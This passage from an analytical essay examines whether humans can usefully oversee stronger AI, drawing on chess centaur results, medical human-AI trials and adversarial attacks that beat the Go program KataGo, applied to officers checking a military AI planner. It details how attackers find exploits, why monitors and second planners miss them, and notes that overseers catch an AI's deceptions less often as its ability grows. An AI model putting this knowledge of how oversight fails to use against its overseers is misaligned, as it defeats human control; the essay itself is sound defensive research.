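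A centaur test could avoid unequal pairings by counting results in pairs of games, as Stockfish's developers do. A centaur would play the same engine on the same hardware from fifty positions, with each side taking White once in each. The positions would be ones from which White wins half the games and draws the rest when the engine plays itself. If the person adds nothing, the expected score is 50–50. If the person raises the centaur's share of wins with White to 60% and cuts the engine's to 40%, the expected score is 55–45. That is about two standard errors from equality, so a hundred games would be enough to show an advantage of that size. Ordinary freestyle games would need several times as many to show the advantage that the 2017 results left possible.

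Announcing the openings beforehand would make the test include the person's preparation, which was a large part of the centaurs' success in the PAL finals. Keeping the openings secret would limit the test to decisions made during the game. Both are worth measuring, and a fair comparison would also let the engine's operator prepare. The person should be able to take back an obvious mouse slip, since the test is meant to measure whether human judgement helps.

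Regan's method offers a second test that doesn't depend on who wins. The organisers could record every move on which the person overrode the engine's first choice, then have a much stronger engine, or the same one with a hundred times as long to run, rate both moves. If the overrides were better on average, the person was adding something. Drawn games would supply as much evidence as decisive ones, and a single 29-round tournament would contain hundreds of overrides. The main weakness is that the rating engine may have the same blind spots as the engine used in play, so it would underrate the person's moves in the positions where human judgement is most likely to be right. Playing out the disputed positions many times between engines would catch some of these cases, but recognising a fortress that every engine misjudges would still count against the player.

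## Whether a weaker partner can improve a much stronger one

A weaker player can improve an engine's play by knowing when to overrule it, as Dagh Nielsen, a club player, did with Rybka in 2007. Whether this can still work when the engine is a thousand rating points stronger depends on how many of its errors the person catches, how many of its good moves the person spoils, and how much each kind of override matters.

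### The override inequality

Suppose a machine chooses wrongly in a share *q* of decisions. A human reviews every choice, overriding a share *h* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones. Overriding a wrong choice gains *G* on average, and overriding a right one loses *L*. The human improves on the machine only if

*q·h·G* > (1 − *q*)·*f·L*

The left side is the average gain per decision from overriding errors, and the right side is the average loss from overriding sound choices.

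The table below uses invented numbers. The same human reviews 1,000 decisions in three situations, overriding 60% of the machine's errors (*h* = 0.6) and 5% of its sound choices (*f* = 0.05). Gains and losses are in units of *L*.

| Situation | Machine's error rate *q* | *G* | Gain | Loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong machine, ordinary decisions | 1% | *L* | 6 | 49.5 | −43.5 |
| Opponent steers play towards the machine's errors | 20% | *L* | 120 | 40 | +80 |
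| Strong machine whose rare errors are disastrous | 1% | 20*L* | 120 | 49.5 | +70.5 |

In the first situation, the machine makes ten errors. The human fixes six of them but spoils about 50 of the 990 sound choices. The human is no less skilled there than in the other two situations, where overriding the machine improves the results.

When a machine error and a needless override do equal harm, this human helps only if the machine errs in more than one decision in 13. (The river example broke even at the same figure, by coincidence.) If the machine errs in one decision in 100, its errors must do more than eight times as much harm as needless overrides for the human to help. If the harms are equal, the human must override fewer than one sound choice in 165. For a machine that errs once in 1,000 decisions, that limit is about one in 1,665. These limits quantify Gwern's argument that the human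 becomes a liability as engines improve.

A reviewer can raise *h* by overriding more often, but that also raises *f*. Raising *h* without raising *f* requires better evidence about the particular case. The formula also leaves out the time spent reviewing. In chess, *G* is smaller than it looks, because a player who rightly rejects the engine's move must still find a better one among thirty or so.

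### Knowing something the machine does not

Researchers on medical diagnosis have reached much the same condition. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts decisions by whether the human, the AI and the final answer were right. When the human's answer prevails over the AI's, the override is corrective if the human was right and the AI wrong, and detrimental if the AI was right and the human wrong. If the team accepts every answer on which both partners agree, these definitions imply that it beats the AI exactly when corrective overrides are more common than detrimental ones. This is the override inequality with *G* equal to *L*.

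A theorem by Peng and co-workers holds that a team generally cannot outperform its best member if it weighs its members only by their overall accuracy. For example, a doctor who knows only that the AI is right 90% of the time and that doctors are right 80% of the time should always follow the AI. To do better than the AI, the doctor needs a reason to doubt its answer for a particular patient.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a good reason to overrule a more accurate predictor. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, even though the observer may be much worse at predicting cinema visits in general. Petrov's knowledge of first strikes was a reason of this kind, as is an officer's question about missing bridging equipment.

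A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to *h*. A doctor who is right in 80% of cases may be wrong in every case the AI gets wrong, if the same blurred images mislead both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore proposes that health systems audit whether clinicians and language models err on the same cases before relying on one to check the other.

In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that people corrected the AI less when it was much stronger, which they call a "dominance trap." In the inequality, *h* falls along with *q*, so the gain from review shrinks faster than the machine's errors do. They also found that a team could keep its advantage despite automation bias if the human and the AI made largely unrelated errors.

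### A simulated centaur

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) used chess programs in every role to measure how much a weaker partner could contribute. Maia played the human's part. It is a neural network that learned from human games to imitate players rated about 1900, well below master level, and it picks the same move as a human more than half the time. Its stronger partner, Leela, had learned only by playing against itself. Neither program searched ahead. The team played any move the two agreed on, and when they disagreed, a third program, called the manager, chose between their moves.

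Researchers first paired Maia with a Leela network of about the same strength. Each version of the team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, starting from each of 500 openings once as White and once as Black.

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Expert chooser looking one half-move ahead | 0.48 |
| Expert chooser, best result at any depth | 0.50 |
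| Trained chooser | 0.54 |
| Oracle | 0.80 |

Choosing at random gave a score between Leela's and Maia's, so simply mixing two styles did not help.

The expert chooser was a stronger version of Stockfish, which evaluated both proposed moves and picked the one it rated higher. Playing for itself and looking 15 half-moves ahead, it would have scored 0.94 against the same opponent, a lead of more than 480 Elo points. As the chooser, it got the team only to about an even score, and looking more than one half-move ahead added very little. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the "curse of knowledge". The expert rates each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it may choose a sacrifice that wins only with five precise follow-up moves, which Maia and Leela then fail to find.

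The trained chooser began with no knowledge of chess, not even how the pieces move. For each disagreement, the researchers played the game out from both moves and trained the chooser on the results. It saw the board but not the proposed moves, so it had to learn which kinds of position suited which partner. It did significantly better than the expert, and its network came to give more weight to pieces under attack. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that choosing between the partners takes some knowledge of chess, and that a person with none would probably fail.

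They also looked for a simple rule behind its choices, like Nielsen's rule that Rybka misjudged king-and-pawn endings. Familiar features such as material, pawn structure and the king's freedom each differed only slightly between positions where it preferred Maia and positions where it preferred Leela. A large network combining these features still improved the team, with a score of 0.47, but a simple weighted sum of them chose the same partner every time. A person could not have written down Maia's advantage as a short list of positions in which to distrust the engine.

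At each disagreement, the oracle played the game to the end after each of the two moves, using the opponent's own program for the replies, and chose the move that led to the better result. A tournament player has no perfect copy of the opponent and so could not do this. The oracle followed only one continuation per move, so perfect choices could score higher than 0.80.

The oracle's score shows that a better move was often available. It is weaker evidence for the value of human judgement, because part of the gain came from knowing in advance which mistakes this opponent would make. The researchers also did not test the oracle with a second Leela in Maia's place, so any other source of plausible moves might have worked as well.

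Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia as it was and paired it with three successively stronger Leela networks, strengthening the opponent each time so that Leela alone scored about 0.5. With the first of these networks, the expert and the trained chooser both still improved on Leela alone, the expert by more. With the two stronger networks neither did, although the oracle still gained a good deal. The oracle followed Maia only sparingly, and they infer from this that Maia's useful contributions lay in a few very consequential decisions. The term *G* in the inequality was large for those decisions, but the expert and the trained chooser could not find enough of them.

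The expert in these later experiments searched further ahead than the opponent and was probably stronger than any human. If that expert could not identify when Maia was right, a grandmaster comparing the same two moves is unlikely to do better.

The human in a real centaur team could help in more ways than the simulation allowed. Nielsen searched lines by hand, prepared openings at home and studied his opponents' habits, while the simulated team could only choose between two instantly suggested moves. But Leela without search is far weaker than a tournament engine, so the gap between a person and today's engines is wider than any the experiment covered.

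### Chess skill and centaur skill

In a real centaur the person both suggests moves and chooses among them, so one might expect strong players to make the best partners. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same people's results with and without engines. Its sample of 3,281 tournaments covers 112 members of the international chess federation who had played in centaur or engine tournaments, and includes their ordinary games from 2000 to 2017. In the engine tournaments the programs chose every move, but people selected and tuned the programs.

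In ordinary chess, a player rated 183 points higher, one standard deviation in this sample, was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In 905 centaur games, the player's rating had almost no effect. The engine's rating did not predict the result either, probably because everyone could get a good engine. But a player whose earlier record as a centaur was one standard deviation better was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win.

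Krakowski and colleagues then compared the skills directly and found no relation between chess skill and centaur skill. Chess skill was slightly negatively related to success in engine tournaments, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.063, 84 observations). Both estimates compare each player with the same player at other times, so they show whether people became better centaurs as their ratings rose. The game results are better evidence on whether strong players make better centaurs than weak ones, and in those games rating hardly mattered.

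The result holds even for 2005 to 2008, before average ratings fell, when the centaur players were nearly as highly rated as the same group in ordinary chess. It is therefore unlikely to be due only to strong players staying away from these events. The researchers could trace the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten of them had studied computer science, data science or software engineering, and only six had official chess ratings, averaging 1994.

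The inequality suggests one explanation. Strong players see more of an engine's errors, but they also trust their own ideas and may override more of its good moves. The study did not record overrides, so its data cannot test this. It offers a different explanation, that experts spend years building one skill and have little time left for another.

The study compares centaurs only with one another, so it shows who makes a good partner for an engine, not whether any team beats the engine alone. Still, it fits the simulation, in which a much better chess player was hardly better at choosing, and learning the partners' habits helped more than playing strength. An army that wanted officers to check an AI planner would do better to select them by testing them on that task than by their record of planning without it.

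### Experiments outside chess

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

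| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against human alone (augmentation) | +0.64 |
| Team against the better partner alone (synergy) | −0.23 |
| Synergy where the AI was the better partner | −0.54 |
| Synergy where the human was the better partner | +0.46 |

The first two rows quantify the average result that Ciancarini and Pareschi cite. The last two are the most relevant to chess. Human–AI teams performed about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger than the human, but better than either alone when the AI was weaker.

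One set of experiments shows the contrast using the same kind of participants, the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, participants in the bird task must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also overrode any correct answers. In the review task, they must have changed at least 5% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

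In more than 95% of these systems, the human made the final decision. The results therefore show that a weaker partner can improve a stronger one when the stronger one decides, as people did with the birds. They provide little evidence about whether a person's advice improves a stronger AI that makes the final decision. A chess player who suggests moves for the engine to analyse and accepts its evaluation does almost no harm, but also cannot correct a fault in that evaluation.

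The experiments mostly used older AI, which classified images or predicted outcomes. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor on generative AI, which writes text and produces images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the old analysis. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy −0.35. The synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone, and it is −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers treat that as an idea to test in further experiments, because those studies may differ in other ways too.

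Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined its 74 papers. The typical study had one session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback. Synergy averaged +0.12 in those and −0.17 in the rest, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. Where people received both feedback and the AI's explanations, it was +0.30, again with wide uncertainty. With explanations alone it was −0.31, perhaps because people found the explanations convincing and could not check them.

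None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies may account for the pattern. The objection is still reasonable, and chess supports part of it. Long practice with their engines helped Stephen and Nielsen in the 2000s, but such practice did not preserve the centaurs' advantage as the engines improved. Berger and colleagues also point out that feedback has to be quick and accurate to teach anything. An officer who overrides an AI planner rarely finds out what its plan would have achieved.

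### Doctors and diagnostic AI

Medicine is the closest comparison to a military staff, because both rely on trained experts whose errors can do serious harm. In several recent trials, AI alone did at least as well as doctors using it.

In 2024, Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to diagnose up to six written cases and gave half of the physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group, yet physicians gained almost nothing from having access to it. In a follow-up trial on treatment decisions, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they still had no clear advantage over GPT-4 alone.

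*From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial with 70 clinicians in which a better method narrowed the gap. The doctor and the AI first diagnosed each case separately, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point.

| Who diagnosed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who gave their opinion before the AI | 82% |
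| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

The AI's lead over the teams was too small to be statistically significant in a trial of this size. Augmentation was large, but synergy was zero or negative. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled such trials and also found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone, though it describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

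*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a dermatology study, provides real values for the terms of the inequality, but with the roles reversed: the physician answered first and the AI's answer served as the check. The 46 physicians made 736 decisions and could revise each after seeing the AI's answer and sources. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong first answers (51%) and changed 23 of their 521 right ones to a wrong answer (4%). The false-override rate of 5% in the invented example is therefore not a harsh assumption about experts. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83% because 29% of the first answers were wrong, which left many to correct. If only 1% had been wrong, the same two rates would fix five answers in 1,000 and spoil about 44.

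*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in routine practice, across more than 100,000 scans, as their hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that it was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. Radiologists also sometimes diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported. In 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days of those diagnoses, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Many of those diagnoses were probably wrong, although treatment can clear a clot in that time and doctors rescan only some patients.

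Some teams do perform better than either partner alone. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* reports 96.8% accuracy for senior doctors, 97% for the AI and 98.1% for the two together. The partners were almost equal, and a formula combined the AI's estimate with the doctor's stated confidence, so neither overrode the other. The comparison used only 100 cases, so a one-point gain is about one patient. In programming, *CentaurEval* (2025) found that people working with Claude Sonnet 4 solved problems that neither solved alone. The model did poorly on those problems alone, and its successors are much stronger, so the result may no longer hold.

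*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard, described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays in which the AI outperformed 78% of them. Seeing its readings did not help the radiologists on average, because they gave its opinion too little weight. The readings helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI handle the cases it is confident about and that doctors take the rest, seeing its opinion only when they are unsure.

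This scheme sends people only the cases where *q* is high in the inequality, and keeps them away from sound choices they might spoil. It could also save a brigade staff a lot of time. But it relies on the machine being less confident when it is wrong. The planner that mistakes radio traffic for a main attack would be very confident about sending the reserve north, so the officers would never see the case.

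## Whether people can notice that an AI planner is being exploited

An AI planner may show high confidence while an opponent is exploiting it, so officers need another way to detect the exploitation in time to change the order.

Finding an exploit, noticing when someone is using it and knowing how to respond are different abilities, and the same person need not have them all. In the river example, someone on the enemy's staff finds out that heavy radio traffic misleads the planner. An officer in the defending brigade must notice, while the trucks are still driving around in the north, that the planner's advice rests on a deception. The brigade must also know how to respond, such as by holding the reserve back until scouts have looked for bridging equipment in the south. The enemy can spend months finding the exploit and fail a hundred times without harm, while the defenders have perhaps half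 an hour and one attempt, and don't know that an exploit exists. The freestyle champions were very good at finding flaws in engines, but that is only weak evidence that they would have noticed an opponent exploiting one against them.

### Two chess positions that engines misjudged

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, found a flaw of this kind before one of his earlier games began. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes reaching a position against Carlos Cruzado that a 2014 opening book had discussed. The book gave only castling, which keeps an extra pawn, and the engines of the time also preferred castling. But the extra pawn can't win. Each side is left with a queen and one bishop, and the bishops move on squares of opposite colours, so neither can challenge the squares the other controls. Black blocks the way on the dark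 squares, and White cannot break through.

Edwards played 21.Rb5 instead, which exchanges one pair of rooks and leaves each side with a rook and a bishop. The pawns are then equal in number, so an engine that counts material finds no notable advantage. But White has a pawn on the queenside that no enemy pawn can stop, and the remaining rook can attack on the dark squares, where White's bishop cannot. Edwards won 56 moves later. The win was much too far ahead for the engines to see, but he writes that a hard-working human could see it.

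Cruzado had days for each move, but if the ending really was winning, he was lost as soon as Edwards moved the rook. To save the game he had to notice the danger several moves earlier, while he was following a line that the book and the engines both approved. (He may have had later chances. Edwards reports that neural-network engines found serious errors in almost all his old games.)

In a game at the 2014 Freestyle Battle, Erdogan Günes missed a winning move that his opponent, the correspondence international master William Fuller, noticed. Günes, playing Black, could continue his attack with a queen check, 34...Qh4+, or play a rook move that would exchange most of the pieces and leave an even ending. Several engines rated both moves as roughly a draw. According to Nickel, Günes trusted the engines too much and chose the rook move. The check would have won, because two moves later Black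 could push a pawn and let a rook be captured, a sacrifice that pays off only about ten moves afterwards. While studying the position during Günes's thinking time, Fuller saw Komodo, one of the leading engines, analysing the check and realised how strong it was. He told Günes after the game.

Günes had thought for three and a half minutes. In later tests on a four-core computer, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check, Komodo took about seven, and Houdini took 80 minutes to show a slight sign of it. Once someone had entered the check and the obvious moves after it, Stockfish needed only half a minute to find the rook sacrifice. Günes therefore had to doubt the engines' evaluation only long enough to make one of them search further, and did not have to work out the win himself. Fuller had not set the position up as a trap, so this was not an exploit, but a trap that relied on the same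 trust in engines would probably have worked.

Chances like these have become rare in chess. Edwards finished the world championship final with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game, against Sergey Osipov, he tried to exploit what he thinks is the engines' last weakness, slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns. He needed Osipov to push one pawn almost the whole length of the board. It took him 37 moves to get the pawn to advance one step, and he judged that the next step would take more than 50. The rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so he tried another plan and drew on move 119.

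### A weak program that beats the strongest Go program

Go offers better evidence than chess because researchers deliberately built an exploit in Go and measured how often it worked. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

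Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest public Go program. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not look inside the network. It used the network to predict KataGo's replies when it searched ahead. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

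The first attack exploited the rule on passing. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when the official count favoured the attacker, and won 99.9% of games this way. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker lost every game after that, so the researchers trained a new one against the patched program.

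The new attacker exploits a different weakness. It first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups, which rarely occur in normal games, and leaves the ring undefended until the attacker can capture all of it. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network may have learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on larger groups.

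The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the Go program KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Under the Elo formula, a 97.3% win rate implies a rating more than 600 points above KataGo's, yet one of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the same attacker comfortably. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weak ones, and an exploit breaks that assumption. A planner's record against ordinary opponents therefore can't show how it will do against an enemy who has studied it.

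KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts played and studied with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the weakness before their attack. Once the attack existed, people could copy it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He studied the attacker's games and then, playing without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs.

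An enemy army could likewise use a machine to find a planner exploit and then teach it to truck drivers.

### What the defences achieved

Wu began training KataGo against the attack in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions he had picked by hand. The original attacker soon stopped winning. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and its win rate recovered to 47%.

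Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. *Beyond the Board* (2024), by the research institute FAR.AI, compares this to the arms race in computer security. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design behind large language models, to see whether the old type had caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

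| Defence | Positions examined per move | Win rate of the new attacker | Computing spent on the attacker, relative to the defended program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 version | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is high because the transformer program was new and had received little training. It played at about the level of top professionals.

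Each defence worked against the attacks used in training. After nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier attackers, though it was about 100 Elo points weaker in ordinary play. But nearly every successful new attack was another version of the ring, with a differently shaped group inside it. A human would find all the versions about equally easy to answer, whereas the programs did not carry over what they learned from one version to the next.

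One attacker found a new weakness by inducing the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from taking stones back. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but far fewer once it examined more than about 1,000. Pelrine could reproduce this trick only against KataGo without search. He did beat the same version with a large ring on his third attempt, when it examined 4,096 positions per move, and he beat the transformer program when it examined 65,536.

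KataGo has since moved to transformer networks, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. The company reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but gives no results against ring attacks. The change of design alone is unlikely to have removed the weakness to these attacks, since the researchers' own transformer had it.

All these attackers could practise against a copy of the program. An army would try to keep its planner secret, which would help, but perhaps less than it seems. Without any retraining, the attacker that had practised on KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that top professionals almost never beat. Pelrine did better by hand and beat a strong version of Leela Zero, because he understood the idea behind the attack. An enemy could look for weaknesses in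 a public model or a captured planner and then try them on similar systems.

### Would a human partner have saved KataGo?

In TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*, Pelrine says of the encirclement, "As a human, it would be quite easy to spot". A game that Wang and colleagues describe in detail supports this. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human would have agreed. At move 20 the attacker began the small group that would become the bait, and from move 74 slowly closed in on the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone with only a few months' experience might have found, and it had more than fifty turns to do so. The game went on for another 109 moves after that, but KataGo had no chance of recovering.

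Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if even an all-knowing observer could not pick a moment at which an ordinary skilled person, taking over the decision, would consistently do much better than the program. None of the Go programs they tested met this standard. Given the decision at the right moment, an amateur would make the correct defensive move virtually every time, so knowing the right reply was clearly not the obstacle.

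That observer does the noticing for the human. Tseng and colleagues defined the test this way because people who had to choose when to step in would need to foresee the program's failures or play better than it throughout, which the researchers thought was often unrealistic. Someone supervising an AI planner also has to choose when to intervene. Neither team tested whether a person working with KataGo would step in unprompted, so we don't know how often a human partner would have saved it.

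Stepping in would have been harder than it looks from a diagram of the finished trap. In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate of its own chances stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often collapses just one move before the capture. The attacker plays like a beginner (the public server ranked it at about novice level) and gives up most of the board, so the supervisor sees an easy win. KataGo also regularly leaves groups alone that an amateur would defend, usually because it has correctly calculated that they are safe. A supervisor who has watched this for a hundred games has good reason to assume that the ring is safe too.

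A supervisor may not always need to notice the exploit. An early version of KataGo partly resisted one of the attacks because it tended to play safe when far ahead. It showed no sign of recognising the danger, but its defensive moves often happened to save the group. A supervisor could deliberately do the same by using a move to secure the program's largest group whenever the program is winning easily. In the override inequality, this reduces the loss from each needless override but doesn't change how often the person catches errors. A brigade could similarly hold back a third of its reserve when the planner predicts an easy victory. The rule gives less protection in an even contest, where one wasted move or one absent battalion may decide the result.

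### People as monitors

Automation bias is the best-documented reason to expect that officers will not step in. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security setting, with advice from an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently. But if the pattern holds for them, a one-day introduction to the planner could make officers worse at monitoring it than no training would.

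A person monitoring a system can also fail because they don't know there is a decision to make. In the Patriot shootings of 2003, the operator who fired on the Tornado had a decision to make, and better evidence from outside the system might have saved the aircraft. The crew that hit the F/A-18 apparently did not know there was anything to decide. Similarly, staff using an AI planner could think they are looking at a draft when units are already receiving the orders.

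An army can't easily tell from its own records whether the officers monitoring its AI planner are failing. If they override the planner less often, they may have learned when to trust it or may have stopped checking it, as with the radiologists who came to reject fewer of the AI's findings. Research on AI oversight finds that overseers become less likely to catch a system's errors or deceptions the further its ability exceeds theirs.

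The effects of these weaknesses multiply. Suppose an officer notices the radio trick half the time, gets the order changed in time in 60% of those cases, and then chooses a good alternative 90% of the time. The exploit then fails only 27% of the time. The earlier calculation for ten brigades assumed 75%, so review saved brigades on average if at least 8% of attacks used the exploit. At 27%, at least about 19% of attacks would have to use it. All these numbers are invented, but they show that the case for a human fail-safe depends heavily on a detection rate that nobody has measured.

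### Checks by other machines

Disagreement between two planners could warn people that one is being exploited. Centaurs compared engines in this way, but Nickel observed that they did so less from 2007 to 2010, when Rybka was so dominant that other engines seemed to add little. An army could lose this check in the same way if it buys the planner with the best test results and drops the rest. Günes might have found the win if he had taken it as a warning when another engine suggested the queen check. But disagreement helps only if it appears in time, and for the first few minutes several engines evaluated the position as a draw.

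A second planner is less likely to expose a deliberate exploit if it shares the first one's flaw. The pass trick was specific to one version of KataGo. By the end of its training, the attacker that used it won nearly every game against the newest network but only about 22% against an older one, so a second opinion from the older network would often have exposed the trick. The ring attack works in some form against every strong Go program that people have tried it on, including the transformer, so a panel of such programs might agree that the ring was safe.

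An easier check is to let the same planner search longer. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move after examining 1,600 options. When it examined 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of them. However, the attacker had learned from stronger opponents to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games against a KataGo that examined a million options per move, KataGo still missed the right move after examining a billion.

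The most direct alternative to an officer's check is to train an AI to attack the planner, as the Go researchers did. It can look for weaknesses before an enemy does, and its attention doesn't lapse. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a computer card game, found that programs closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an attacker trained to beat them, though the researchers ran only one attack on each defence. If the same is true of military planners, ordinary matches between two of them would not reveal which was safer to rely on.

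The attacking program might also be useful as a live monitor. At the end of the games that the pass trick won, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99.5%, while the attacking program's estimate was almost exactly right. An army could run its attacking program's evaluation alongside the planner's and alert an officer whenever the two estimates differed sharply. The Go researchers did not test this use, and the ring attacker's estimates were not always reliable. In some games it missed the chance to capture, perhaps because it also misjudged rings.

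A trained attacker's failure to find a weakness is only weak evidence that a program is safe. During the nine rounds in Go, the attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly because their training had got stuck, which made the defended programs of those rounds look safer. The final attacker then beat all of them. Other methods may help to widen the search, such as one described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) that looks directly for situations in which a program does badly, without training an attacker. Human testers can also find weaknesses. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained attacker eventually beat every program tested on a fighting game, and human testers found that a defensive posture with well-timed low kicks beat the programs fairly consistently.

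| Check | Exploits it would probably catch | Exploits it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Officers reviewing plans | Those that look wrong to anyone with general knowledge, given enough time | Those hidden in long calculations, or that resemble an easy victory |
| A second planner of a different design | Flaws peculiar to one planner | Flaws that come from shared training methods or data |
| More time for the same planner | Traps that close within a few steps | Traps that close late, and anything missing from the planner's information |
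| An AI trained to attack the planner | Those its training happens to reach | New variants, and tricks outside its simulation |

The radio deception could get past all of these machines. If every planner receives the same intercepts and no simulation includes trucks with transmitters, their answers would not differ in a way that exposes it. An officer who asks about bridging equipment is using information the machines lack. With the ring in Go, by contrast, a machine found a flaw that thousands of attentive people had overlooked, and people could then recognise it easily. An army might therefore get the best protection by using machines to search for exploits in peacetime and teaching officers to recognise the ones the machines find, though this would not prepare anyone for a trick the machines had missed.

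### An exercise that would measure it

Go would be the easiest place to start testing this. Strong amateurs would supervise the 2022 version of KataGo over a long series of games and could override any move. Most opponents would be ordinary programs, but a few would use the ring attack. The supervisors should never have heard of the attack, which may now be the hardest condition to meet. One group would get no warning, a second would learn that some opponents had found a flaw, and a third would get a signal at the last moment when the ring could be saved. Comparing the first and third groups would show how much failure comes from not noticing the attack, since both would face the same positions. The ordinary games would show how much the supervisors' overrides weaken play when there is no attack.

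A military version of this experiment needs an attacking team with a copy of the planner and several weeks to find exploits, some by hand and some by training an AI to attack it. The defending staffs would then fight the same scenarios under four conditions: full deference to the planner, hybrid command, an alarm from a second planner, and hybrid command with the alarm. Observers should record when an officer first voices a doubt, when the order changes, and what the new order is, because a late warning and a bad response need different remedies.

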